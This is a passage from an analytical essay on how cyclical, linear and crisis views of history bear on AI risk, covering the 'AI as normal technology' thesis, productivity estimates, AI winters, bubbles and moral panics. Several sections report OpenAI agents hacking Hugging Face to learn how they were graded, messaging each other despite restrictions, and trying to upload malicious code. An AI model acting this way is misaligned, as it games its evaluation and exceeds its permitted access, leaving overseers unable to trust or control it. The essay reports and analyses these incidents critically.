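Geraci's comparison with religious apocalypse fits Kurzweil's Singularity well but Ord's argument less well. An apocalypse comforts believers by telling them how history will end, whereas Ord gives a one-in-six chance of disaster and asks for better policies. Sagan also allows that civilizations can fail. Still, the thousands of safe centuries after the danger somewhat resemble a promised kingdom, and they are the part of the hypothesis with the least evidence.

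Hans Blumenberg, another German philosopher, answered Löwith in *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age* (1966). He argued that in Christian belief the end comes from outside history, whereas progress comes from what people do within it. The idea of progress grew out of particular experiences, such as astronomers improving on observations made centuries before. It became a theory of all history only later, when people used it to answer the big questions that Christianity had answered and people still asked. The idea of a time of perils fits this account closely. Concern about nuclear weapons was a response to the weapons themselves, but the further claim that this century decides the fate of the universe is an answer to a much older question about what human history is for.

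Even if Löwith was right that the whole idea descends from the Book of Revelation, it could still be true. Georges Lemaître, who proposed in 1931 that the universe began from a single "primeval atom", was a Catholic priest, and the astronomer Fred Hoyle disliked the theory partly because it sounded like Genesis. Measurements of radiation left over from the early universe settled the matter in Lemaître's favour. Anyone's views can also be challenged by tracing their religious origins. Gray's conviction that human beings don't morally improve, for example, has an obvious ancestor in the doctrine of original sin.

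An idea's origin affects how much people's belief in it counts as evidence. Suppose a habit inherited from religion makes people see a decisive crisis in one ordinary century out of ten, instead of MacAskill's one in a hundred. The feeling of living in such a crisis is then ten times weaker as evidence. With MacAskill's starting figure of 1 in 100,000, the probability that this century is decisive drops from about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. With Ord's 5%, it drops from 84% to about a third. The charge of religious origin therefore weakens arguments based on a sense of crisis, or on the number of intelligent people who share it, but not arguments based on how many warheads exist or how an AI system behaves in a test.

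### If the danger never ends

The time of perils hypothesis supports two conclusions, which the substitution test separates. The first is that the risk this century is high. Replacing the safe future with a dangerous one, or with a cycle, does not affect this conclusion, because later changes in the risk cannot alter its current level.

Anyone who thinks existential risk is high now must also think that it rose recently. If it had always been 20% a century, the chance of surviving 2,000 centuries would have been about 1 in 10¹⁹⁴. Someone who insisted that nothing fundamental ever changes would therefore have to put the risk very low. But hydrogen bombs, engineered viruses and AI systems are physical evidence of a rise, and people can examine them without a theory of history. The size of the rise is harder to judge, and Ord's estimate of one in six could easily be too high or too low.

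The other conclusion, that reducing the risk outweighs other causes because the future at stake is vast, depends heavily on how high the risk is in later centuries. The figures below hold this century's risk at 20% and the value of each century constant, and vary only the later risk. The cyclical and decline rows extend Thorstad's method with invented numbers.

| After this century | Value of a 10% cut in this century's risk |
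|---|---|
| Risk falls to 0.1% for good (time of perils) | 20 centuries |
| Risk is 0.1%, but a century at 20% recurs every thousand years (cyclical) | 1 century |
| Risk stays at 20% | 0.1 centuries |
| Risk rises to 50% and stays there (decline) | 0.04 centuries |

The answer varies by a factor of 500 even though the danger this century stays the same. The cyclical row is the most instructive, because nine out of every ten centuries in it are safe and it still loses 95% of the value. The astronomical argument requires either that humanity reach safety and stay there, or that later centuries be so much more valuable than this one that even a few of them count for a great deal.

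Reducing extinction risk may outweigh other causes even if this century is not uniquely dangerous or uniquely important. Suppose, for illustration, that a billion dollars could cut a 20% risk of extinction this century by one ten-thousandth of its size. That would save an expected 160,000 lives among people alive today, at about $6,000 each, which is close to what the best malaria charities achieve. Whether a billion dollars could do that much depends on facts about AI laboratories, vaccines and arms control, and the answer is the same under every view of history in the table.

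## The skeptics' case from gradual change: AI as an ordinary technology

The claim that this century is uniquely important depends heavily on forecasts that AI will change the world within years. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, call AI a "normal" technology but expect it to matter about as much as electricity did, and to take decades to do so. They made this case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) object to being called AI skeptics. They are skeptics here only in that they doubt both that AI will transform society soon and that it is likely to cause an existential catastrophe.

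These skeptics see history as linear progress, and they think people and institutions limit its speed. They reject technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own logic and society can only adapt to it. Many superforecasters also assume that change will be slow.

### From a new method to a changed workplace

Narayanan and Kapoor divide technological change into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider process in which its use spreads while firms, habits and laws adapt.

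Progress can be fast at one stage and slow at the next. AlphaZero, a game-playing AI system, learned to play chess better than any human within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more driving, which produced better data. That loop took more than two decades because a car learning from its mistakes on a public road can kill someone.

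Medicine has the same problem. The American software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is useless for spotting an illness before the doctor does. Partly because complex models fail like this, most organizations that use software to predict crime or insurance claims still rely on decades-old statistical techniques.

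On this account, the economic effects would arrive slowly even if invention sped up without limit. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore tell readers not to count a disappointing new model as evidence for their view, or a breakthrough as evidence against it. That makes the view hard to test with news about AI models, but they say rapid adoption in tasks where mistakes have serious consequences would count against it.

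Their argument about safety is separate, and they say a reader can accept either argument without the other. They think AI working alone will seldom be much more capable than people working with AI, except in a few tasks, such as chess, where calculation speed decides the result. Firms can then keep control with ordinary methods, such as audits, monitoring, automatic shut-offs and strict limits on what a system can access. A system also has to work reliably in minor tasks before anyone trusts it with major ones. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them from the shop, its owner would shut it down long before anyone put a similar system in charge of a factory.

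They conclude that society has time to adapt, and that governments should use it to build resilience, the capacity to limit harm and recover from it. Their proposals include protecting the free press and whistleblowers, hiring technical experts into government, and building early warning systems. They also want more competition and openly available models, though they admit that if they are wrong, these measures would make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They oppose nonproliferation, meaning attempts to restrict powerful AI to a few developers, because the knowledge is already widespread and because the flaws of a few models would affect everyone who relied on them.

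### Forty years of electric motors

The historical evidence comes mostly from factories. Electric light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881. But according to the History News Network, an observer in 1900 would have found little sign that electricity was making business more efficient. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on the work of the economic historian Paul David, who explained the delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). In 1900, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories.

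A steam-powered factory had one huge engine, whose belts drove every machine at the same speed. Builders stacked the floors around the engine to keep the belts short. An owner who replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor gained very little. The big gains came from putting a small motor on each machine, because owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work and run each one only when needed.

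This meant a new building and a different kind of workforce. According to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*, workers had more autonomy in the new factories, so owners had to change how they recruited, trained and paid them. Owners also didn't want to scrap equipment that still worked. Eventually mains electricity became cheaper and more reliable, and new limits on immigration made American workers more expensive. Productivity leapt in the 1920s, about forty years after the first generating stations.

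The story is good evidence that reorganization can take longer than invention, but weaker evidence for the forty-year figure, because part of the delay came from waiting for electricity to become cheap and old buildings to wear out. AI reaches firms through computers they already own. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that instant delivery removes a step, but they think it has made diffusion only slightly faster, since the hard steps come later. They point to air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though everyone can see the harm caused by the delay.

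*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that gradual effects don't make AI continuous with earlier inventions such as electricity. The objection is right, because a slow start is compatible with almost any later course. There is also some tension in how Narayanan and Kapoor use history. They dismiss numerical estimates of AI risk because no useful reference class exists, but they use electricity, computers and the internet as a reference class for the speed of adoption. The best defence is that adoption depends on firms and habits, which have changed little, while the risks depend on the machines, which have changed. This defence works as long as people, rather than AI systems, do the adopting.

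### Acemoglu's multiplication

Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel Prize-winning economist at MIT, reached a similar conclusion without the analogy. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he estimated how much AI would raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. For small changes, the rule is

productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

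A firm that spends 5% of its budget on translation, and finds a way to translate 10% more cheaply, saves 0.5% of its budget. Acemoglu did the same calculation for the whole American economy:

1. AI could eventually help with about 19.9% of tasks, weighted by what they cost.
2. Within ten years, using it will be profitable for about 23% of those, so it affects 0.199 × 0.23, or 4.6%, of all tasks.
3. In experiments, AI cut labour costs by about 27%. Labour makes up roughly 53.5% of the cost of the tasks in question, so the total saving is 0.27 × 0.535, or 14.4%.
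4. The gain over ten years is 0.046 × 0.144, or 0.66%.

That is less than 0.07% a year. In a $30 trillion economy, the full gain would be worth about $200 billion a year by the end of the decade, which is a large sum but far from transformative. Acemoglu then lowered the estimate to 0.53%, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn and later gains will have to come from harder ones.

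Acemoglu's multiplication is correct, but his inputs are rather old. The 23% came from a study of computer vision, and the 27% from two experiments with early language models, one on writing and one on customer support. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel (2024) put other published estimates into the same formula and got gains of 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year. Their median was 0.68, about ten times Acemoglu's figure. The table below shows the effect of raising his inputs one at a time, using invented numbers after the first row.

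| Assumption | Tasks affected | Cost saving | Gain over ten years | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's figures | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% | 0.07% |
| AI is profitable for every task it could help with | 19.9% | 14.4% | 2.9% | 0.3% |
| The saving also doubles | 19.9% | 28.8% | 5.7% | 0.6% |
| AI also reaches half of all tasks | 50% | 28.8% | 14.4% | 1.4% |

The last row would be an excellent decade by the standards of rich countries, but it is still far from explosive growth, partly because the formula counts savings on existing tasks and ignores new products, faster research and reorganized workplaces. Someone who applied it to factories in 1900, multiplying the share of costs that went on power by the saving from an electric motor, would have got a small number that was about right for the next ten years but far too low for the 1920s. Acemoglu and the Princeton authors therefore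 agree about the near future for different reasons, and anyone who finds the comparison with electrification persuasive should expect Acemoglu's estimate to be too low eventually.

### Fast models, fast uptake, slow output

People on both sides of this argument tend to conflate how good the models are, how many people use them, and how much more the economy produces. The models have improved very quickly, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't dispute that.

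Individuals have also taken up AI quickly. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, less than two years after the first mass-market product. Personal computers had reached 20% after three years. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a computer cost far more than a chatbot, and that most people used AI so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

Some of their later examples have held up less well. In the September 2025 guide, they noted that ChatGPT gained its first 100 million users in two months but took about a year to gain the next 100 million. But OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users in October 2025, and more than a billion people now use AI. They also noted that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users chose its "thinking" models on any given day, almost a year after OpenAI released them. Use of these models rose dramatically when GPT-5 began choosing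 the model automatically. That change to the product immediately removed much of the deep barrier that users' habits had seemed to pose to diffusion.

Hours of use are a better measure than numbers of users. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, who ran the 2024 survey, later estimated that Americans used generative AI for 4.1% of their working hours in November 2024 and 5.7% in August 2025. If that growth continued, the share would double about every nineteen months and pass half of all working hours in 2030. It probably won't continue so smoothly, because the keenest users adopt the technology first. Still, the trend suggests that adoption will take years rather than decades, at least among individual workers.

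Firms have adopted AI more slowly. In the US Census Bureau's regular survey, the share of businesses using AI to produce goods or services rose from about 4% in autumn 2023 to about 10% two years later. A business counts as a user even if it has changed nothing else about how it works.

The effects on pay and output have been smaller still. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) compared survey answers from 25,000 Danish workers with official records of their jobs. Workers who used chatbots saved about 3% of their time, but the records ruled out any average effect on earnings or hours larger than 1%. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026), the American journalist Derek Thompson accepted the case for slow effects on jobs because economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that seemed vulnerable to AI.

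The evidence supports the claim that AI's economic effects have been slow so far, but ChatGPT appeared only four years ago, which is too recent to tell how long the delay will last. Four years after the first electric generating stations opened, people would have seen no productivity gain whether it was going to take ten years or forty.

### Slow change can still do harm

A long delay doesn't guarantee that the change will be safe. *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* accepts the comparison with earlier technological revolutions but reaches a much darker conclusion. Farming fed more people, but they ate worse, caught more diseases and fought larger wars, and the essay puts the recovery about ten thousand years later. Industry made goods cheaper, but factories, pollution and crowding killed people living nearby.

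Someone could have spent an entire working life in Britain's Industrial Revolution and seen very little of the benefit. The economic historian Robert Allen estimates that British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. In 1841 a newborn in rural Surrey could expect to live about 45 years, and one in Liverpool about 26.

The essay's wider survey is less convincing. It adds writing, iron and electronics to the list, but ChatGPT supplied both the list and the case against each item, in answer to a question the essay calls leading. A commenter pointed out that large cities had been deadly since Rome and that child labour was normal long before factories, so some of the suffering was not new. Vaccines, sanitation and refrigeration helped people almost immediately. The essay explains these exceptions by arguing that some inventions do good directly,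 whereas those that change production or coordination tend to help the powerful first. AI belongs mostly in the second group, although it may also produce new medicines.

The bad period lasted about ten thousand years for farming and about a hundred for industry, and the essay suggests that the one for AI could be much shorter still and possibly much worse. Two cases can't establish a trend. But a shorter transition is not obviously better, because it gives people less time to develop remedies like sewers.

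Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept the historical point. Their original essay describes the exploitation and inequality of the Industrial Revolution, and predicts that AI may bring job losses, surveillance and concentrated power. They consider these dangers more important than a machine takeover, and wrote in the guide that they should have made it clearer that resilience is meant for such harms too. The objection therefore counts mainly against readers who find the word "normal" reassuring. It doesn't show that AI threatens human survival, since humanity survived both revolutions and its population grew.

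### Agents that nobody adopted

The four stages assume that a technology does nothing until somebody decides to use it, but an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, may act without that decision. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) describe in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* how hundreds of OpenAI agents gained access to the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how they were being graded in an evaluation. Other OpenAI agents messaged each other through an old wiki despite restrictions on doing so, and others attacked a software repository and tried to upload malicious code.

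Hugging Face had not adopted these agents, and OpenAI was still testing them. This counts against the guide's claim that AI's risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it. It also weakens the argument that a system must earn trust in small tasks before it can do serious damage.

Narayanan and Kapoor had already answered part of this objection in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, their May 2026 reply to Thompson, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Thompson agreed with them about jobs but thought AI's dangers might justify extraordinary restrictions on companies. Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that attackers don't have to wait for organizations to adopt anything. Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more. For years, automated tools that anyone could download have found software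 flaws faster than any unaided human, and they have mostly helped defenders. The same reasoning applies to an agent that attacks on its own initiative, because a well-protected server is equally hard to break into whether or not a person directs the attack.

Their September 2026 essay presents their view of the incidents as a middle ground between those of the cybersecurity and AI safety communities. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) want a broad set of defences that includes alignment but makes resilience, now the most neglected part, central.

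This is a reasonable policy, but slow adoption is no longer a reason for it and, if anything, adds to the danger. The reply to Thompson lists schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as poorly defended, and these are also the slowest to install anything new. A hospital that needs ten years to adopt a useful AI system may need nearly as long to adopt defences against a hostile one.

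Narayanan and Kapoor have also become more open about what could overturn their framework. In 2025 they said in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if AI systems learned to improve themselves. By July 2026, Narayanan was defending the framework in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) as correct "unless and until" a discontinuity such as self-improvement occurred. He still argued that no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work, because much of what limits AI lies outside the laboratory. His argument is plausible for jobs, but the Hugging Face incident shows that it is less plausible for security.

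### Five years instead of forty

One historical premise of the skeptics' case is that adoption takes about forty years, as it did with electric motors. Suppose organizations instead rebuilt themselves around AI in five years and nothing else changed, so that AI systems were no more capable or hostile than before.

Faster adoption would most weaken the case for regulating each industry as evidence of harm appears. Suppose a problem becomes visible when 5% of firms use a technology, a regulator needs four years to study it and enforce a rule, and adoption follows an S-curve from 5% to 95%. When enforcement begins, about 9% of firms would be using the technology if the curve takes forty years, but about 85% if it takes five. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that very rapid adoption could leave regulators too late to intervene, but reply that they had seen none in high-stakes work. If adoption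 took five years, governments would have to write many of the rules in advance, which is the kind of precaution they distrust.

Help for workers would also change. If a career lasts forty years, every worker retires over that time and the next generation can train for different jobs. Over five years only an eighth retire, so retraining and unemployment insurance have to cover people mid-career. Government efforts to speed up adoption, which Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend, would be much less necessary and might do harm.

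Early warning systems, whistleblower protection, better cybersecurity and screening of orders for synthetic DNA are worth having at either speed, though a five-year timeline makes them more urgent. The case against nonproliferation also mostly holds. If rivals can copy a leading model within months, restricting it delays them by only months, however fast firms adopt it. On the shorter timeline, though, those months would matter more, because defenders could get a larger share of their preparations done in them.

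*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) proposes that AI is continuous with earlier technologies if labour markets, schools and laws adapt to it within years, and probably isn't if it overwhelms them within months. By that standard, a five-year transition could still be normal. A government could therefore be right that AI is an ordinary technology even if much of its policy was designed for slower technologies.

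The recommendation to favour competition and open models is the hardest to settle, because it depends more on whether AI systems will stay controllable than on how fast they are adopted. Faster adoption would give open models to more defenders sooner. It would also leave less time to withdraw support for open models if AI systems turned out not to be controllable, and nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

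## The skeptics' case from repetition: AI winters, bubbles and moral panics

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly but steadily, while other skeptics expect the present boom to end as earlier ones did. Like Polybius and Ibn Khaldun, these skeptics see history as cyclical, but their cycles are much smaller and involve research funding, investment or public fear instead of regimes. People often call all three cycles "hype", which can mislead because a laboratory can lose its grants while its science is sound, and a company's shares can collapse while its product keeps improving.

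### Two winters

An AI winter is a period when funding for AI research and interest in it collapse after a boom. *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* (2018) dates the first winter to 1974–1980 and the second to 1987–1993.

Rash promises preceded both AI winters. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, said that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that the perceptron, an early neural network, could solve only a very limited range of problems. Reports to the British and American governments in the early 1970s were extremely negative, and both countries cut funding sharply.

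The second boom centred on expert systems, programs that apply rules written by specialists. These programs often failed in situations the rules did not cover, because the specialists had relied on common sense they never thought to write down.

In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) blames AI's repeated booms and winters on people's poor understanding of intelligence. A breakthrough leads to bold predictions, which attract funding, and funders withdraw when progress stalls. Mitchell finished a PhD in 1990, during the second winter, and remembers being advised to leave the words "artificial intelligence" out of job applications.

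Mitchell thinks four mistakes feed the optimism. Researchers treat success at a narrow task as a step towards general intelligence, which the engineer Stuart Dreyfus compared to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon. They expect tasks that are easy for people to be easy for machines, although walking down a crowded pavement has proved harder to automate than chess. They name programs and tests after human abilities, such as "reading comprehension", and then take the names literally. They also assume that intelligence needs only a brain, without a body or emotions.

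Chauvet (2018), in *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate*, claims that the cycle repeats about every 30 years, with peaks of criticism around 1958, 1988 and 2018. Early successes lead researchers to claim too much, philosophers and psychologists attack the claims, and some form of winter generally follows. During the winters, a few researchers quietly keep working while computers get faster, and their work and the faster computers together produce the next round of successes.

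The dates fit this pattern badly. Chauvet's main evidence for the 1958 peak is a report that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published in 1965. The first winter began in 1974, sixteen years after 1958, and the second began in 1987, a year before 1988. Applying the same intervals to 2018 would put the start of the next winter in either 2034 or 2017.

Any prediction of a third winter rests on only two cases, so the 75% chance given by Laplace's crude rule means little. Two winters also provide only one interval, which can't show whether the cycle has a fixed length. *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, published the same year as Chauvet's paper, covered the same two winters and concluded that the third spring seemed here to stay, at least for the time being.

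So far that conclusion has held up better. Mitchell thought in 2021 that the cycle was "likely to continue", but the largest boom in the field's history followed. Chauvet describes a test of common sense by the computer scientist Hector Levesque, which asks, for instance, whether the trophy or the suitcase is too small when the trophy won't fit in the suitcase. By the early 2020s, language models could answer such questions about as well as people. One of Mitchell's examples of the monkey-and-moon mistake was the claim that GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, was a step towards general intelligence, but the claim was right, given what GPT-3's successors can now do.

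Some of Mitchell's argument still holds. Robots are still much worse at tidying a kitchen than language models are at mathematics, and models still make mistakes that no person would make. But both earlier winters came after methods that worked in demonstrations failed in wider use. The current methods have not stalled, and their products already have a mass market. A third winter could still happen, but it would probably have a different cause.

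Suppose another AI winter comes anyway and lasts six years, like each of the earlier ones. A forecaster who gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving within ten years, with an equal risk in every year, would have to lower that to 31% if progress stopped completely for six of them. The chance of AGI arriving within sixteen years would be 60%. Assuming a complete stop overstates the delay, because research continued through the earlier winters. In 1989, in the middle of the second winter, Yann LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Labs built a neural network that read handwritten postcodes.

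Assuming steady progress instead of cycles therefore moves the expected arrival of powerful AI forward by a few years at most, and gives no reason to think it would be more or less dangerous. A winter would give safety researchers more time if their funding survived it. But it would be a reason not to prepare only if it delayed powerful AI by decades, and neither past winter lasted that long.

Mitchell also makes an argument about danger that doesn't depend on cycles. Bostrom imagined a superintelligent AI that uses up the earth's resources to make paperclips. Mitchell doubts that a system could be so capable and still lack basic common sense, since human intelligence seems inseparable from emotions and culture. However, language models have acquired a good deal of common sense from text alone, and this has not reliably stopped them from misbehaving. For example, the OpenAI agents that hacked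 Hugging Face presumably had enough common sense to know that nobody wanted them to do it.

### Bubbles and what they leave behind

The theory of investment cycles has more cases to support it. In *What Is AI's Place in History?*, the economist Carlota Perez (2024) counts five technological revolutions: the Industrial Revolution, which began in the 1770s, then steam and railways in the 1830s, steel and electricity in the 1870s, oil and mass production in the 1910s, and computing in the 1970s.

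Each revolution starts with an installation period, when investors pour money into the new technology and governments mostly stay out of the way. Share prices rise far above what the companies are worth, and Perez (2002, quoted in Stratechery) calls the system "structurally unstable" because of this gap. A crash follows, and the recession and public anger after it push governments to write new rules. The technology then spreads through the whole economy in a deployment period, or golden age. The British railway mania of the 1840s, for example, ended in a panic, and the Victorian boom began about two years later. Perez (2021) adds in *A Sustainable Golden Age Could Lie Ahead* that a new revolution comes together only once the previous one is exhausted.

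This is a better mechanism than Chauvet's, because it explains why investors overspend and what stops them. But the gaps between the starts of the revolutions range from about 33 to 63 years, so the theory can't predict when the next crash will come.

Writers also disagree about where AI belongs in the sequence. Perez considers it part of the computing revolution, as plastics were part of the age of mass production, because it depends on microprocessors and the internet. Burnett, in *Understanding Technological Revolutions*, calls it the core of a new revolution. Battelle Media's *Is AI the “Big Bang” or Merely a “Turning Point”?* (2025) rightly says that much depends on the answer. If AI starts a new revolution, decades of turmoil may lie ahead, but if it belongs to the computing revolution, the golden age is overdue.

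The Irish Times' *Brace for a crash before the golden age of AI* (2025), a column reprinted from the Financial Times, puts AI in the "manic installation phase" of the computing revolution. Perez told the columnist, "I have not seen a golden age happening without a crash." But that revolution already had a crash, when the dot-com bubble burst in 2000. If a second crash can be added whenever events require it, the theory is easier to fit to past events than to use for prediction.

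A crash is plausible even without the theory. The column reported that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would spend $750 billion on data centres in 2025 and 2026. In July 2026, 虎嗅网's *让它崩* ("Let it crash", 2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site, put revenue from generative AI at $175 billion a year. It forecast that three cloud companies would invest over $450 billion in AI in 2026.

Those figures make the boom look worse than it is, because data centres earn money for years after a company pays for them. Warren and Gildea (2026), in *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI*, estimate that revenue covers 143% of the yearly cost of the data centres now in service. Most earlier busts came after companies had built ahead of demand from paying customers, which AI companies as a whole have not yet done.

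Gildea found about 200 technology booms that needed large physical construction, and three in four ended in a bust. In those busts, share prices fell by a median of 58% within three years of their peak. Warren and Gildea calculate that AI revenue must grow 64% a year to cover the cost of the data centres that companies have committed to for the next two years. Growth of 30% a year, which would be fast in almost any other industry, would cover only about 63% of that cost.

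Some of the current revenue may also be circular. 虎嗅网's *谁会刺破AI泡沫？* (2026) summarizes an article by the investor Ruchir Sharma, who points out that technology giants invest in AI companies that then buy the giants' services. If 30% of the revenue behind the 143% figure were circular, the margin would disappear. Sharma thinks rising interest rates in the bond market could end the boom. Labia (2026), in *Take shelter! The wave of AI mania is about to break*, finds the classic signs of a late-stage mania, including record borrowing and soaring valuations. The Irish Times' *Are we ready for the AI bubble bursting?* (2026) warns that the longer the surge lasts, the more damage its end is likely to do.

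The Levy Institute's *Minsky's Vision and the Coming AI-Induced Crash* draws instead on the economist Hyman Minsky's theory that good times encourage people to borrow more than they can safely repay. On that theory, the technology hardly matters, because finance would have produced a bubble in something else.

Investors can lose their money even if the optimists are right about AI. Advance's *The AI bubble with four clocks out of sync* gives the example of investors who need profits by 2028 from a technology that matures in 2032 and that firms widely adopt only by 2038.

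AI could keep improving after a crash. The data centres, the trained models and the people who know how to build them would remain, and bankrupt owners would sell computing power cheaply. 虎嗅网's *很多人想简单了，未来可能经历多次AI泡沫* (2026) points out that electricity kept spreading after many American power companies failed in the crisis of 1893. But railway lines and power stations last for decades, while AI chips become outdated in about five years, so a long slump would waste much of what the boom had paid for.

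A crash would slow progress, because developers have relied on ever more computing power. Suppose half of progress comes from higher spending, and the other half from better methods and cheaper chips. If a crash froze spending for three years, progress would continue at half speed and fall a year and a half behind. Spending's true share could be higher, but even if it accounted for all progress, the delay would be three years.

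Whether AI investment is steady or moves through booms and busts has a modest effect on when AI becomes powerful, and none on whether its aims conflict with ours. It has more effect on whether society corrects mistakes in time. In Perez's sequence, governments write most of the important rules after the crash, so dangerous systems that appear during the boom will arrive before those rules exist. Perez's cycle is therefore a reason for more concern about AI risk, although people usually cite it to dismiss the excitement about AI.

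"Let it crash" welcomes a violent crash, arguing that a soft landing would leave powerful interests in place. Hoping for one is reckless. Perez cites the 1930s as a time when crisis produced bold economic reforms, but also when populist anger helped Hitler.

### Panics about new technology

The third argument is about public fear. In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the several hundred children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film. Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, finds similar alarms about novels, comic books, television, video games and social media, and explains them by a cycle with four stages:

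1. People blame a new technology for a problem that already worries them, often one affecting children.
2. Politicians gain attention by promising to act, but leave it to scientists to find answers.
3. Scientists have no general theory to build on, so they start again with the same basic questions they asked about the last technology.
4. Research moves too slowly to guide policy, and a newer technology takes over as the object of concern.

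*What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* suggests unfamiliarity as a further cause. People are less likely to think a technology corrupts the young if they have experience with it, so each generation worries about what came after its own childhood. Socrates complained that writing would make the young forgetful, and hardly anyone worries about that now.

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay his firm a16z published in June 2023, the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen dismissed fears of AI as the latest moral panic about technology. He wrote that every new technology that matters, from electric lighting to the internet, has set off such a panic. Guzman (2023) reported his complaint of "hysterical fear and paranoia" in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’*. Andreessen conceded that many technologies have had bad outcomes and that a panic doesn't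 prove there is nothing to worry about, but he thought panic makes it harder to deal with the real problems.

Orben's account supports him less than it seems to. In it, a panic usually fades because a newer technology distracts everyone, whether or not anyone has answered the original question, so a forgotten fear has not necessarily been refuted. Orben also observes that utopian and dystopian predictions share a technological determinism, since both assume that a technology affects everyone in the same way. That criticism applies equally to people who expect AI to save the world and people who expect it to end the world.

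Lists of past panics also leave out the warnings that proved right, because nobody now calls those warnings panics. In 1925 Alice Hamilton, a Harvard expert on industrial poisons, warned that leaded petrol would endanger the public. The United States did not ban it for road vehicles until 1996, and the last country to sell it stopped in 2021. The factory inspector Lucy Deane reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was harming British workers, a century before Britain banned asbestos completely.

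Successful warnings are easier to miss, because they prevent the harm that would have confirmed them. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to restrict the gases, and the layer is recovering. Early portable cameras may be a similar case. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* includes them among the technologies that caused a "privacy panic" before people accepted them. But in 1890 the cameras helped persuade two American lawyers, Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, to propose a legal right to privacy, which courts later recognized. People may have stopped worrying partly because the law had changed.

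Suppose that out of 100 warnings, 60 are baseless, 25 are sound and heeded, and 15 are sound but ignored. Only the last group leads to visible harm, so a historian who counts disasters will conclude that 15% of the warnings were right, when the true figure is 40%. Someone who collects only amusing mistakes will find none that were right.

Even a complete list would not help Andreessen much. If every important technology causes a panic, as he claims, then dangerous and harmless technologies are equally likely to cause one, so the panic over AI is not evidence for or against AI being dangerous.

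Andreessen could make a better argument by counting technologies instead of panics. Most inventions have done more good than harm, which is a fair reason to start with a low estimate of the next one's risk. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, object that the past is an unreliable basis for predicting AI. They are right, but the past is still a reasonable place to start if people then look at how AI systems behave.

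The fear of human extinction also fits the panic pattern rather poorly. In most of Orben's cases, adults worry about other people, especially children, and consider themselves immune. Worries about children's use of chatbots fit this pattern much better. People who fear AI catastrophe, however, expect to be among the victims, and they include researchers who built the technology, such as Hinton. Andreessen answers that some of them exaggerate the danger to make their work seem important, that others earn their living from AI safety, and that the movement has become an apocalypse cult. Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten* fairly complains that he psychoanalyses worried people instead of addressing the issue.

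His one direct argument about the danger doesn't depend on history. He says AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and that it can't want to kill anyone because it is not alive. If that were right, it would settle the matter without any appeal to past panics. But a chess program plays to win without being alive. A system can pursue a goal in ways its owners dislike without having feelings or a survival instinct, as the agents that hacked Hugging Face did.

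The substitution test gives its clearest result here, showing that the cycle of panics bears mainly on how people talk about AI. If public alarm had always been an accurate guide to danger, opinion polls and newspaper headlines about AI would be strong evidence of a threat, whereas on the cyclical view they are nearly worthless. The results of laboratory tests and the date when AI becomes powerful would be the same in either case.

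It can still affect whether society reacts in time, because people who have heard many false alarms may ignore a real one. Orben does not conclude that fears about technology are foolish, and expects someone to invent a seriously harmful technology eventually. Orben recommends that governments act before the science is complete, monitor the results and correct their mistakes, favouring technologies that are easy to change. That is sensible advice for social media and most uses of AI, but it would not work for a system that people could no longer switch off.

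## Accelerationist arguments from inevitability and stagnation

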